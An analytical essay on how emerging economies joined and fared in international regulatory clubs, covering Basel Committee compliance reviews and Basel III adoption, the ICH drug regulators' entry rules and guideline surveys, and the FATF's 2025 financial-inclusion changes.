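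The committee checks its members through the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme. One part tracks whether members adopt each standard on time. In the other, reviewers compare a member's published rules with the Basel text and grade them compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant.

The reviewers graded every member's capital rules in a first round between 2012 and 2016, and its rules on the 30-day liquidity requirement in a second between 2014 and 2017. A third round, on long-term funding and large loans to single borrowers, ended in December 2025. The table gives six members' overall grades for their capital rules.

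| Member | Review published | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| China | September 2013 | Compliant |
| Brazil | December 2013 | Compliant |
| United States | December 2014 | Largely compliant |
| European Union | December 2014 | Materially non-compliant |
| India | June 2015 | Compliant |
| Indonesia | December 2016 | Largely compliant |

Indonesia's financial regulator told the public that it had received the same grade as the United States and a higher one than the EU. The new members did better than the two largest founders, but not better than all of them, since some, such as Japan and Switzerland, also got the top grade.

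The EU received the lowest grade for its rule on derivatives. Basel III requires banks to hold capital in case the other side of a derivatives trade becomes less creditworthy, but EU law exempted trades with most non-financial companies, pension funds and governments. The low grade is evidence that reviewers did not go easy on large markets, which Drezner's theory suggests they might do. The EU kept the exemption despite the grade.

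China, India and Brazil did so well partly because members could correct their rules during a review. India's central bank said it had changed a number of its guidelines because of its own self-assessment and the reviewers' findings. Turkey's bank regulator made similar changes before the cut-off date for its review in January 2016. The grades therefore describe the corrected rules. Another reason is that China often translated Basel texts directly into its own rules, even before it joined the committee. Rules written this way will match the standard closely, whereas the EU and the United States had to fit the standard into a large body of existing law and past political bargains.

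A good grade is also weak evidence that a country's banks are healthy, because reviewers assess the rules, not how supervisors enforce them. India was compliant in 2015, and in some respects stricter than Basel required. Its state-owned banks then reported growing amounts of bad loans, which Walter thinks had little to do with any departure from Basel rules.

Officials reviewing one another may also be too generous, as the economist Stephen Cecchetti has warned. Still, some of the reviews led to changes. The trade report *Basel members make progress on regulatory alignment* counted 98 flaws reviewers had found in national rules, and members had fixed most of them, though some countries were slow. Founders still fall short of the top grade, as the United Kingdom did in December 2025, when it was graded largely compliant on long-term funding and large loans, according to Crowdfund Insider's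 *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025).

### Who was late

The new members look worse on timeliness. Walter counted how many of 19 Basel standards each member had not begun to adopt on schedule as of May 2019. Emerging economies were late on more standards, on average, than rich members as a group, but on about as many as the United States and fewer than Australia. Mexico and China were the slowest of all, and India was moderately behind.

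This is consistent with China's 2013 grade, which measured how closely its capital rules matched the standard at that time. The count measured how many later standards China had started to adopt.

The count has flaws. Three of the 19 standards did not apply to every member. A standard that a member had started but not finished adopting did not count against it, which Walter says made the EU in particular look better than it was. The count also treats all standards as equally important, though several post-crisis standards concern derivatives, and a country whose banks trade few of them loses little by waiting.

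By late 2026 the main question was how far members had implemented the final part of Basel III, which they had agreed to put into force on 1 January 2023. According to the Basel Committee, three quarters of members had published all the necessary rules by 30 September 2026, but only 47% had finished putting them into effect. The new credit risk rules were in force in around 85% of members, up from around 80% a year earlier, and the market risk rules in just over 40%. These figures leave out Russia, which has not updated its progress since 2021. With few exceptions, the other members have told their banks to apply the whole package by April 2027.

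China's banks have applied the new rules since January 2024, and Brazil has been phasing them in since 2023. Most of the package has been in force in the EU since 2025, and the Bank of England published its final rules in January 2026, according to the consultancy Forvis Mazars' *Basel III*. Canada, another founder, started in 2023, so the founding members included both early and late adopters.

India is later than China. Its central bank issued final rules on market risk in September 2026, and they take effect on 1 April 2027 (Business Standard's *RBI issues Directions on Minimum Capital Requirements for Market Risk* (2026)). In October it issued revised rules on operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, errors and failed systems, with the same starting date (Business Standard's *RBI tightens operational risk capital norms for banks from April 2027* (2026)). A rule on derivatives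 was still a draft in August, and it offered simpler treatment to banks with small derivatives books (Business Standard's *RBI proposes new derivative-risk capital framework effective April 2027* (2026)).

India's rules are late, but its minimum leverage ratio will be higher than Basel III's 3%, at 4% for its most important banks and 3.5% for others (Business Standard's *RBI revises bank leverage ratio norms, new framework effective April 2027* (2026)).

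The United States still had no final rules at the start of December 2026, though the Federal Reserve and other regulators had proposed them three times, each version more lenient than the last. A 2023 draft would have raised common equity requirements by 16% for the banks it covered, and a 2024 version by 9% for the largest banks, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. The March 2026 proposals would instead cut requirements by 4.8% for the largest banks, 5.2% for the next group and 7.8% for smaller ones, according to Federal Reserve estimates reported in National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*.

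A large bank that must now hold $100 billion of common equity would have needed about $116 billion under the 2023 draft and would need about $95 billion under the 2026 proposals. The comparison is rough because the three estimates cover different groups of banks and the 2026 figures combine several proposals. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote that month, as Schroeder (2026) reported in *Bowman*.

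A cut might still leave the United States at or above the Basel minimum, because some American rules were stricter than Basel's. Bowman (2026), in *Capital Rules for the Real Economy*, presented the changes as removing overlapping requirements and matching capital to actual risk. Under the Basel Committee's *RCAP assessment schedule for member jurisdictions* (2025), reviewers are due to grade the new American rules on risk-weighted assets in the second quarter of 2029, and those of China, India and Brazil at the end of that year.

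Walter warned in 2019 that the greatest short-term threat to the committee might come from its rich members. In 2017 a senior Republican in Congress, Patrick McHenry, had complained that the Federal Reserve was negotiating bank rules "among global bureaucrats in foreign lands". Some said an American was chosen to lead the FSB in 2018 to discourage the Trump administration from disrupting its work. China and Brazil have so far kept their promises on the final part of Basel III sooner than the United States, although the usual worry about admitting developing countries is that they will not keep theirs.

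### Adoption outside the committee

The evidence does not show that admitting emerging economies made Basel rules more acceptable to non-members. Of the 100 non-members surveyed, slightly fewer had started on Basel III than on Basel II, though they may have had less time because Basel III was newer. Non-members had widely adopted Basel I long before the committee admitted emerging economies, when it was still a club of rich countries.

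They also copied the rules unevenly. Hohl and colleagues, reporting on that survey for the Bank for International Settlements in 2018, found that countries differed widely in which capital and liquidity rules they had adopted. Few had made much progress on the leverage limit or the long-term funding rule. Walter, citing the same study, adds that these differences had grown under Basel III. Jones and Zeitz (2017), whom he also cites, called adoption in developing countries "shallow and highly selective".

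Some of this selectiveness is sensible. In the research that te Velde summarizes, regulators in Bolivia, Kenya and Tanzania picked the parts that suited them. Politicians and regulators in Ghana, Pakistan and Rwanda were more ambitious, as were those in the West African monetary union, where international institutions pushed for the rules. The researchers warn against too much ambition. A poor country that adopts all of Basel III may occupy its few trained supervisors with risks that its banks do not take.

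The rules fit poorer countries badly for several reasons:

- Standard risk weights depend on credit ratings, and few firms in poor countries have them. A loan to an unrated company generally counts at full value whether the company is strong or weak, so a bank gets no reward for choosing its borrowers carefully.
- Some of the largest risks in these countries are missing. A firm that earns shillings but borrows in dollars may be unable to repay if the shilling falls, and the rules may not cover this danger to the bank.
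- Many of the rules need data and staff that supervisors do not have.
- Strict capital requirements may lead banks to lend less to small firms, or push lending to companies outside the banking rules.

Beck and Rojas-Suarez made a similar case in 2019, writing for a task force of the Center for Global Development, a think tank. They pointed out that Basel III also affects poor countries that never adopt it. When a European bank has to hold more capital, it may charge more for loans to Africa or stop making them, and its African subsidiaries may lend less too. The task force wanted regulators in each region to agree on simpler versions of the rules. It also suggested rotating seats on the Basel Committee for countries outside the G20, modeled on those of the UN Security Council.

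Walter doubts that regional agreement would be much easier than global agreement. Asia's banking systems differ from one another more than those of the G20 do, and if neighbouring countries had different simplified rules, banks would be tempted to move business to the country with laxer rules. He would prefer the global bodies to issue general guidance first. He thinks rotating seats are a reasonable compromise, and some officials from emerging members supported them.

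Most such officials, however, were content with the present membership plus regional consultations, though some admitted that the committee mostly used these to tell outsiders about its work. In te Velde's summary, development was a marginal subject in the committee's debates ten years after Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa joined. This is a reason to doubt that a few emerging economies will speak for the rest, since once they join they have their own interests to defend, including keeping the club small.

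### Why the new members stayed

None of the new members left the committee or threatened to, although some were unhappy with how little influence they had. Duvvuri Subbarao, who ran India's central bank from 2008 to 2013, made the sharpest complaint. After leaving office he wrote that rich countries would settle a deal among themselves before a meeting and then present it for approval, so that emerging markets had "a vote but not a voice". His predecessor, Y. V. Reddy, also complained that North America and Europe dominated. A later deputy governor, N. S. Vishwanathan, thought this was slowly changing.

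The founders also kept the top jobs. In 2019 a Spaniard succeeded a Swede as the committee's chairman, and a Canadian succeeded an American as its secretary general. Some emerging-country officials told Walter privately that they would like more non-Western candidates.

He argues that they stayed because membership brought benefits besides influence, mainly the chance to learn. Indonesian officials valued even the working groups on subjects well beyond their country's current needs, such as the clearing houses that stand between the two sides of a derivatives trade. They also said a 2014 FSB review had helped them move bank supervision from the central bank to a new agency.

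Members could also monitor the rich countries' regulators. Brazil and Indonesia had suffered from a crisis that started in American and European banks, and the International Monetary Fund had failed to spot the danger. A seat on the committee let their officials see problems in those banking systems without relying on the Fund.

Status was a smaller benefit. Some officials said that rich countries now treated them as contacts for their region, and that membership gave them a little more weight in arguments at home. One such argument took place in India in 2018, when the government wanted the central bank to be less strict with banks. The bank's governor, Urjit Patel, resigned that December.

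If learning is the main benefit of membership, new members have a reason to accept that rich countries dominate the committee, because rich countries have the experienced regulators. They also have a reason to oppose admitting many more countries that have little to teach them. This would explain why so few officials wanted a larger club, and would help explain why no one set up an Asian rival, which would have offered its members more influence but less expertise.

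The evidence for this theory is fairly weak. It comes largely from off-the-record conversations in 2019 with current and former officials, many of whom had attended the meetings. Officials who travel to Basel several times a year have reason to say the trips are useful. They may also prefer talking about learning to admitting they could not change the rules.

Walter supports the interviews with nine emerging members' written replies to their reviews. Almost all the replies are warm, but they are diplomatic documents. Mexico and Indonesia both wrote that their review had let them improve the "consistency of our capital framework with international standards", and India's and Turkey's replies also share much of their wording. Some replies describe changes to national rules, which are better evidence, though a regulator can change a rule to get a good grade without learning much.

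It is also unclear how much of this learning required membership. Walter notes that many regulators react just as positively to reviews by the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, which non-members also receive. The best test would compare members with similar non-members, such as Indonesia with Thailand, to see whose supervision improved more after 2009. Walter doesn't make this comparison.

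A simpler explanation is that membership demands very little. A member that adopts a standard late, or only in part, risks nothing worse than a poor grade, and the rules leave it plenty of national discretion anyway. Leaving would free it from almost nothing, and it would lose its veto over proposals that threaten its interests. Walter accepts that discretion and the veto both matter. A country that stays only because membership demands little should send few people and speak mainly when its own interests are at stake, while one that stays to learn should also attend technical groups that don't concern it yet. The Indonesian officials' account fits the second pattern, but records of who attended which groups would be better evidence than interviews.

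China is probably the member whose influence matters most. Officials from other countries told Walter that China's influence had grown since 2009, though it was still below that of the United States and the main European members. China disliked the term "shadow banking", which the FSB used in the title of its annual report on lending outside the banks. The FSB now calls this "non-bank financial intermediation", possibly because of China's objection.

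## The drug regulators' club requires adoption before entry, 2015 to 2026

The Basel Committee invited new members by economic weight, and the FATF evaluated China and India but admitted them despite serious gaps in compliance. The ICH requires a drug regulator to apply three of its guidelines before it can join. The influence of new members should also be easier to see in the ICH, because no crisis in drug regulation pushed the founding members to change the rules anyway.

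### The 2015 reform

For its first 25 years the ICH was formally a conference. Its founders ran it through a steering committee, and the World Health Organization (WHO), Canada and Switzerland attended as observers. In 1999 the ICH set up a group for contact with other regulators. Brazil, China, India and South Korea joined that group at different times. In 2012 the steering committee gave regulators the final say over guidelines, which reduced drug companies' power.

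The new association held its first assembly on 23 October 2015. In its announcement, reprinted in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *ICH announces organisational changes as it marks 25 years of successful harmonisation* (2015), the ICH said it expected more regulators to take part in a "truly global initiative". Regulators from the old contact group could become observers automatically.

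The founding members gave up more control over the final vote than over the agenda. Only regulators vote on guidelines, and 14 of the 19 member regulators in June 2026 had joined since the reform. On a simple count, those 14 could outvote the other five, the American, European, Japanese, Canadian and Swiss regulators.

However, the management committee, which recommends new subjects to the assembly, has permanent seats for the six founders, Canada and Switzerland. EFPIA, the association of European research-based drug companies, has two permanent seats. Other members have to win election. In 2024 the elected seats went to the regulators of Brazil, China, Saudi Arabia and South Korea and to two industry associations, according to *「ICH福岡会合」開催される* (2024), a newsletter from JPMA, the Japanese drug companies' association.

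The founders also supply most of the people who write the drafts. Of the 759 experts in the ICH's working groups in May 2021, the founders, Canada and Switzerland had sent 441, or about 55 for each of those eight members. The ten newer members had sent 218, or about 22 each. This matters because, as Lall argued about banking, officials rarely start again once experts have finished a long technical draft.

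### How regulators got in

The three entry guidelines are Q1, Q7 and E6, which the ICH calls its first tier. Q1 covers the tests that show how long a medicine keeps at a given temperature and humidity. Q7 covers how factories make active ingredients, the substances that give a medicine its medical effect. E6 covers how to run a clinical trial, including patients' consent, record-keeping and the duties of doctors and companies.

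A regulator must also have taken part in the ICH's work, normally as an observer. Turkey became an observer in 2018 and a member in 2020 (Mezher, 2020, *ICH updates on upcoming guidelines, adds new participants*). According to PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas, an industry association seeking membership must have attended at least three meetings in the previous two years and must represent companies worldwide.

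South Korea became a member faster than Turkey. It was listed as a new observer in 2016 and was a member by the end of that year, as was Brazil. Both had already worked with the ICH through the old contact group, so the short wait understates how long they had been involved.

In September 2016, the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *ICH and Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme* (2016) found no expectation that China or India would join the ICH soon. But China joined nine months later and pledged to implement the guidelines. The pledge was weaker evidence of adoption than a record of implementation, and the ICH may have been flexible because China makes so much of the world's medicine. By 2019, though, nearly all the regulators in an ICH survey, including China's, had implemented the three entry guidelines.

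Egypt was the first African member, according to Citeline's *Egyptian Agency Becomes First ICH Member From Africa, Get Rights To USP*. Nigeria and South Africa followed in November 2025. A 2024 survey found that Argentina, Nigeria and South Africa, all now members, applied the guidelines on stability and clinical trials, but that one of the three was still working on Q7.

| Date | Members | Observers |
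|---|---|---|
| End of 2015 | 8 | 2 |
| End of 2016 | 13 | 22 |
| End of 2018 | 16 | 28 |
| June 2021 | 18 | 33 |
| November 2024 | 23 | 38 |
| November 2025 | 25 | 41 |
| June 2026 | 25 | 43 |

The number of observers has grown much faster than the number of members. An observer can attend meetings and send experts to working groups without promising to apply any of the club's standards, so observer status may suit many regulators better than membership.

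The entry guidelines have changed since Nigeria and South Africa qualified. The ICH adopted a rewritten E6 in January 2025 and a second part of it in June 2026, and the new Q1 came out in November 2026. Newer members now have to update rules they only recently put in place. The founders have to update theirs too, but they have more staff and probably know the new texts better because they sent most of the experts.

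### Why India is still outside

Despite the size of its drug industry, India was still not an ICH member in 2026. In 2016 Theresa Mullin, who led work on the ICH at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), said that India had not attended meetings and that "We haven't seen any particular interest."

The clearest account of Indian objections concerns a different body, the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme, whose members align how they inspect drug factories. Its chairman, Paul Hargreaves, said in 2016 that much of India's industry opposed joining because the country would have to raise its standards considerably, at great expense. Some people also argued that Indian patients could not afford medicines made to those standards. India's commerce ministry, however, was interested in joining.

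The same argument probably applies to the ICH, because its Q7 guideline sets standards for factories even though the ICH does not inspect them. Indian companies that export to the United States or Europe already have to satisfy regulators there, so India's membership would change little for them. The new costs would fall on companies that sell only at home, which gain nothing from having their data accepted abroad. India's government would therefore have to impose costs on many small firms to gain a vote, when it can already comment on drafts and send experts as an observer.

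This explanation fits the evidence, but it is an inference and doesn't explain why China chose differently. China's regulator also had problems. Hargreaves said that its separate regional inspectorates made it hard to join the inspection scheme, and Mullin had seen similar difficulties over the ICH. China may have cared more about membership because its government wanted Chinese companies to develop new drugs, and shared trial rules matter far more for new drugs than for copies of old ones.

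### Do the new members apply the guidelines?

The ICH commissioned the Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science (CIRS), a research firm in London, to survey its members in 2019, 2021 and 2024. CIRS asks each regulator which guidelines it has put into effect and whether it changed them. It then asks drug companies what they have seen. The survey separates implementation, meaning the regulator has adopted a guideline, from adherence, meaning it applies the guideline in daily practice.

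The second tier, after the three entry guidelines, has five guidelines. Three cover side-effect reports, one covers the dictionary of medical terms used in those reports, and one covers the layout of an application for a new medicine. All other guidelines are in the third tier. The 2024 figures come from GMP Publishing's *ICH* and Eglovitch's *ICH survey shows uptick in guideline implementation* (2024).

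| | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer members surveyed | At least 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Companies that replied | 32 | 30 | 26 |
| Second-tier guidelines in use | 47% | 64% | 73% |
| Third-tier guidelines in use | Not studied | 70% | 79% |

Growing membership could produce a rise like this even if no regulator adopted more guidelines. The 2024 survey added Egypt, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom, and the UK had followed ICH guidelines for decades as part of the EU. If the six earlier regulators had stayed at 64% and the four additions had averaged 86.5%, the overall figure would have reached 73%.

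But the 73% is too low to be a simple average of all ten regulators. Nine of them applied at least 80% of the second tier and the lowest applied 40%, so the average must be at least 76%. The third-tier figure is too high to be a simple average. Scores ran from 5% to 95%, and only seven regulators reached 50%, so the average could not have been above 77%.

Both figures probably follow the six regulators surveyed in 2021, in which case the rise is real for those six. If one of them applied 40% of the second tier and the other five applied 80%, the average would be 73%. The ICH's explanation is also consistent with this, since it credits the third-tier increase to Brazil, China and Turkey, all of which were in the 2021 survey. The second-tier increase came mostly from wider use of the medical dictionary and of an electronic format for reporting side effects.

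Regulators may also have been generous in their answers, because they grade themselves and the ICH uses the survey to check whether newer members qualify for the management committee. Companies mostly agreed with the regulators' answers, which makes this less of a concern. But *ICH survey shows strong level of guideline implementation* (Eglovitch, 2021) reports that every company in the 2021 survey developed new drugs, so the survey may have missed problems that makers of generics (copies of medicines whose patents have expired) would have noticed.

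Some regulators said adoption was slow in 2021 because they lacked staff or did not understand a guideline. Others said a guideline conflicted with local law or contained additional requirements. Brennan (2019) reported in *ICH Survey Shows Wide Adoption of Guidelines Among Regulators, Industry* that in 2019 observers had changed the guidelines most often, newer members less often and founders least. The regulators said their changes only made the guidelines clearer.

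Founders do not always follow the guidelines either. In 2024, the five founding and standing regulators had each implemented at least 86% of a selection of newer guidelines, but their adherence ranged from 28% to 86%. Some of the low adherence may be due to timing, since companies can't judge how a regulator applies a guideline until they have used it. ISPE, a pharmaceutical engineering society, lists China and Egypt among the first to implement two recent guidelines on laboratory methods, along with the EU, the United States and Switzerland. Its list does not include Japan or Canada.

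We cannot tell from the surveys how much membership increases adoption. The entry rule selects regulators that were already willing to apply the guidelines, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommended. It probably also leads some observers to adopt guidelines sooner than they otherwise would have. To separate these effects, CIRS would need to follow observers that applied to join and similar ones that did not.

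### Does joining bring new medicines sooner?

Companies usually seek approval for a new drug in the United States or Europe first and submit it elsewhere months or years later. *Harmonizing health* (2025), by staff of the drug company Sanofi and of CIRS, examined whether this delay shrank after a country became involved with the ICH. Using data from 14 multinational companies on new drugs submitted between 2004 and 2023, it compared each country's three-year median delay before its involvement with the three-year median in 2022.

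| Country | Status in the ICH | Change in delay (days) |
|---|---|---|
| China | Member | −622 |
| Brazil | Member | −289 |
| Indonesia | Observer | −279 |
| Taiwan | Member | −143 |
| Saudi Arabia | Member | −71 |
| Singapore | Member | +12 |
| India | Observer | +40 |
| Malaysia | Observer | +43 |
| South Korea | Member | +77 |

The study's text gives −73 days for Taiwan, which does not match its chart. With either figure, the delay fell in five places and rose in four. It fell in four of the six members.

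The study's summary describes membership as having a "positive impact" on delays, but the method can show only a correlation. The study has no comparison with countries that stayed outside, where delays may also have been falling as companies learned to submit drugs in many countries at once. It also counts observers as involved, which makes the result harder to interpret because Indonesia's delay fell by nine months although it had not promised to apply any of the club's standards.

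China's delay fell the most, but its government was overhauling the whole drug approval system in the years around its entry. That reform could have shortened the delay by itself, and it may also be why China joined. In South Korea the delay rose by 63%, which implies a starting point of only about 120 days. Companies already treated South Korea as an early market, so it had little to gain from joining.

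A stronger study could compare regulators that joined in different years. If membership shortens delays, Brazil's should start to fall after 2016 and Egypt's only after 2023, whatever was happening elsewhere. The results would still cover only new drugs from large companies, though most patients in Brazil or Egypt more often need cheap copies of old ones.

Shared guidelines have not led all members to trust one another's decisions. A regulator can shorten its review by relying on another country's approval. In 2021 and 2022, Singapore did this for 72% of the new-drug applications in the study and Egypt for 45%, but China and South Korea did it for none. A company may therefore save a great deal by using the same trial data in China and South Korea, but still go through two full reviews.

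### Which guidelines serve the newcomers?

The founders created the ICH with new drugs in mind. Regulators in emerging economies spend more of their time on generics, so guidelines on generics are a good place to look for new members' influence.

To sell a generic, a company usually has to show that the generic is bioequivalent to the original, meaning that it delivers the same amount of the drug into the blood at the same speed. The company gives both versions to healthy volunteers and compares the results. The ratio of the generic's results to the original's, including its margin of error, must fall between 80% and 125%. A generic with an estimated ratio of 95% passes if the margin runs from 88% to 103% but fails if it runs from 78% to 116%, in which case the company may need to test more people.

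Two guidelines deal with this. M9 lets companies skip the human test for drugs that dissolve easily, if the tablets also dissolve quickly enough in the laboratory. The ICH published a draft in June 2018 (Mezher 2018, *ICH Advances Guidance, Adds New Members*) and adopted the guideline in 2019. M13 sets a common design for the human tests. Its second part, which the ICH published as a draft in 2025, covers companies that have tested one strength of a tablet, say 100 mg, and want to sell 50 mg tablets without another trial. The ICH was still working on M13 in June 2026.

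M9 and M13 both suit Brazil, China and other newcomers, but the evidence suggests that others started them. The international association of generic-drug makers joined the ICH in June 2016, according to Citeline's *IGBA Celebrates ICH Re-Election And CEO Committee Progress*, and work on M9 began later that year, before Brazil was a member. M13 came largely from the FDA, which proposed in 2018 that the ICH write a series of guidelines on generics. An FDA official also led the working group. The United States had its own reason to want the guidelines, since more competition from generics lowers American drug prices.

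India benefits from M9 and M13, though it voted for neither. Its exporters can use one study in several countries, which is what they would have asked for. This is probably because the FDA and the generic-drug makers wanted the same thing. It is hard to attribute to the size of India's own market. India's companies also make biosimilars, which are near-copies of biological drugs such as antibodies, and the ICH is working on guidelines for those too.

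E17, the guideline on trials that run in several regions at once, looks at first like a concession to Asia. It advises companies to plan one trial for all regions and check whether the drug works similarly in each. A company may group patients from similar places. For example, patients from Japan, South Korea and China could count as one East Asian group if the relevant genetic and medical differences between them are small. This can save a company from running a separate trial in each country.

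But Japan, a founder, led the work on E17, which began in 2014. The ICH adopted the guideline in November 2017, five months after China joined. Chinese experts may have contributed earlier, since outside regulators could join working groups from 2011, but China's vote came too late to shape the text. DIA Global Forum's *Meeting Highlights* reported that companies later said in an industry survey that China, Japan and South Korea could all do better at accepting grouped patients. The survey was small, with 15 answers to one question that EFPIA (2021) reproduced.

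The FDA also led the rewriting of E6, the guideline on clinical trials. Academic researchers in many countries had complained that the old version required as much paperwork for a low-risk trial of a familiar drug as for a trial of a new one. The ICH began planning a "GCP renovation" (GCP is good clinical practice) soon after the reform. Under the new text, researchers should match their checks to the risk. The second part, adopted in June 2026, covers trials that use data from ordinary medical care or let patients take part from home, and it allows doctors to obtain consent by video call (Eglovitch 2026, *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines*).

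Hospitals with little money for trials gain from this in Nigeria as much as in Britain, but complaints from researchers in rich countries are enough to explain it.

The revision of Q1 is a more likely example of the newcomers' influence. Medicines spoil faster in heat and humidity, and the ICH wrote its original stability guideline for the mostly temperate climates of its founders. In 2003 it added a guideline for hotter countries, but withdrew it in 2006 after some of those countries chose to test under more humid conditions. The draft of the new Q1 brought hot and humid climates back into the main text. Brazil, Singapore and other members with such climates had joined by then, and no founder needed the change for its home market. But companies in founding countries also had an interest in the change because they sell in the tropics, so the revision doesn't prove the newcomers' influence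 either.

The management committee's choice of subjects has changed less. In June 2018, at the meeting where China, Singapore and South Korea first won seats on the committee, the assembly took up five new subjects. These were laboratory methods, continuous manufacturing, electronic trial plans, trials that change design as results come in, and interactions between drugs. They mostly concern companies that develop new medicines. But the newcomers had not yet had time to propose subjects of their own, and a guideline can take five years or more to finish. Swissmedic reported that in June 2026 the assembly approved a strategy that will include a revised process for choosing subjects.

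### The WHO changes its definition of a strict regulator

The ICH's expansion also affected a WHO rule. The WHO had used ICH membership as a shortcut for identifying "stringent regulatory authorities", a label that organisations buying medicines for poor countries relied on to decide whose approvals they could trust. The shortcut was reasonable while the ICH's members were a few rich regulators with long records.

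After 2015 a regulator could join the ICH by applying three guidelines, so membership was weak evidence of how carefully it reviewed new drugs. The WHO therefore proposed to change its definition of a "stringent regulatory authority", as Pink Sheet's *ICH Expansion Prompts WHO To Review Definition Of 'Stringent Regulatory Authorities'* reported, and EFPIA agreed that a review "makes sense". The WHO first restricted the label to regulators with ties to the ICH before 23 October 2015. It later began to replace the label with its own list, based on assessments of each regulator.

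Newcomers therefore joined the ICH without a benefit that the founders had received automatically. Brazil's regulator could vote on guidelines, but its membership did not allow buyers to treat its approvals as equal to Switzerland's. The new list is fairer in principle, since a regulator can earn a place by its work, though an assessment takes time and staff.

### Industry's part in the rules and the costs for poorer countries

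Critics of the ICH have long objected that companies help write the rules they must follow. Three of the six founding members are associations of research-based drug companies. Industry experts also sit in the working groups, and industry associations have a say in the technical text at Step 2. Large companies might accept expensive requirements that smaller rivals cannot meet, or press regulators to drop tests that protect patients.

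In the ICH's defence, the companies hold much of the data and experience that a good guideline needs, and regulators have had the final say since 2012. Makers of generics and non-prescription medicines now have seats, so the research-based companies no longer speak for the whole industry. These points are fair, but they concern the end of the process more than its beginning, when the working group writes the first draft.

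Patients have had much less say. When the ICH began, the founding regulators thought the WHO could best represent them. In a 2021 anniversary publication, Fernand Sauer, who once represented the European Commission at the ICH, urged patient groups to apply for observer status and argued that they should take part directly. Others in the publication doubted this would work because the guidelines are so technical.

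For poorer countries, the cost falls first on the regulator. To use the electronic format for side-effect reports, it needs a working computer system, people trained to code each report, and hospitals that send reports. A small agency might do more good by spending that money on finding fake medicines. Toshiyoshi Tominaga, a former Japanese official at the ICH, argued that regulators benefit from working towards a guideline even if they cannot fully apply it. This is more convincing for Q7 than for the electronic format, because partial improvements to a factory still make medicine somewhat safer, but a partly built reporting system may be of little use.

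Local manufacturers that sell in only one country also bear the full cost of testing to ICH standards, but save nothing on trials abroad. Patients benefit if these companies' medicines become safer, but lose if the companies close and imports cost more. The ICH does not exempt countries with such manufacturers. New members can apply three guidelines first and the rest later, but the guidelines are the same for every member.

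Most of the poorest countries take part in the ICH, if at all, through regional groups. The East African Community has one observer seat. When it first joined the ICH's contact group in 2011, it represented Burundi, Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda.

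## The FATF makes room for poorer countries, 2009 to 2026

The FATF's rules can keep honest people from opening bank accounts, because banks must identify their customers and many poor people have no passport or proof of address. In February 2025, when about 1.4 billion people had no bank account, the FATF told countries to allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is low. In October 2024 it had also made the poorest countries less likely to be put on the grey list. Many of the countries that gain most from these changes are not FATF members, whereas China won extra time for its own banks under the loss-absorption rule.

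### Why banks turn people away

A bank that opens an account for a criminal may pay a large fine, while a bank that turns away an honest street trader loses very little. Many banks therefore check more than the rules require. Some refuse whole groups of customers without looking at each case, which the industry calls de-risking. CGAP's *FATF’s Revised Inclusion Guidance* names refugees, people on low incomes and charities among those who lose out. (CGAP is a development partnership that works on financial services for poor people.)

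The same thing can happen to a country. A bank in a small country usually needs an account with a large foreign bank to send and receive dollars. Suppose the large bank earns $50,000 a year from that account and spends $80,000 on checks. It will probably close the account, and local importers and families with relatives abroad must then find another way to move money. CGAP points out that small economies often have weaker controls but also less dirty money, and that the FATF had not explained how a large bank should weigh the two.

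Grey-listing can make this worse. *FATF Greylisting and Financial Inclusion*, a paper from the London security think tank RUSI, draws on interviews in Nigeria and with people from other countries that had been on the list, including Kenya, Pakistan and the Philippines. It found that most of the harm comes indirectly, from governments rushing to get off the list. They tighten their rules, which raises banks' costs and makes banks more cautious about whom they serve.

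The evidence for this is thin. RUSI notes that nobody has consistent figures on how a listing affects access to accounts. Worldwide, 79% of adults had an account in 2024, up five percentage points from 2021, so the rules have not stopped access from growing.

The FATF has its own reason to care about people without accounts, because they use cash and informal money dealers, which the police find harder to trace. But its standards also require banks to turn some people away, for instance when a bank cannot complete its checks satisfactorily.

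### From advice to a requirement

The Dutch presidency of the FATF argued in 2009 that getting more people into banks and fighting money laundering were complementary aims. According to CGAP's *Revised FATF Guidance on Inclusion Finalized*, this was a new idea at the time. The FATF issued guidance in 2011 describing financial exclusion as a money-laundering risk in its own right. It revised the guidance in 2013 and 2017, and formally committed to promoting inclusion in 2019.

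The guidance had little effect in practice. Recommendation 1 still left simpler checks optional, and CGAP found that governments and banks were reluctant to call anything low-risk. They had good reason to be cautious, since evaluators look mainly for gaps in a country's controls, and excessive checks do not leave one.

In October 2024 the FATF proposed changing the Recommendation itself. It received more than 140 responses and adopted the new text in February 2025. The table compares the old and new texts, including the notes on how to apply the Recommendation.

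| Subject | Before 2025 | Since February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for any measure | "Commensurate" with the risk | "Proportionate" to the risk |
| Simpler checks where risk is lower | A country may allow them | A country must allow and encourage them |
| Banks | May simplify their checks | Must consider varying their checks with the type and level of risk |
| Supervisors | Review how a bank assesses its risks | Also review what the bank does about them, partly to prevent excessive checks |
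| Customers a bank never meets in person | An example of possible higher risk | An example only if the bank lacks suitable safeguards |

The first change is the least important. The definition proposed in the FATF's *Public Consultation on AML/CFT and Financial Inclusion* covered "a proportionate or commensurate measure", so the two words meant the same thing. The FATF switched partly to match the language of development bodies. The second change matters most, because a government that bans simpler checks altogether now fails to meet the standard.

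### What a bank may do for a customer without papers

A market trader with no identity card might want to save $20 a month. The FATF's notes already allowed a bank to open a low-risk account and verify the customer's identity later, once the money passing through the account reached a set amount. The bank could also monitor the account less closely, but it still had to ask who the trader was, and it could not use the simpler checks if it suspected a crime.

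Since February 2025 the trader's government has had to permit and encourage this. The bank's supervisor must also consider whether the bank is doing more than the risk justifies. Opening the account by phone is no longer in itself a sign of higher risk if the bank has suitable safeguards.

The FATF's guidance of June 2025 goes further. Where two measures would both control the risk, the "least burdensome option" is normally the right one. Suppose the bank could either ask for a passport or accept a letter from a local official and cap the account at $200 a month. If the letter and the cap control the risk well enough, the bank should normally choose them. Under the guidance, inclusion also means active use of an account, so a cap too low for the trader's business would be hard to defend.

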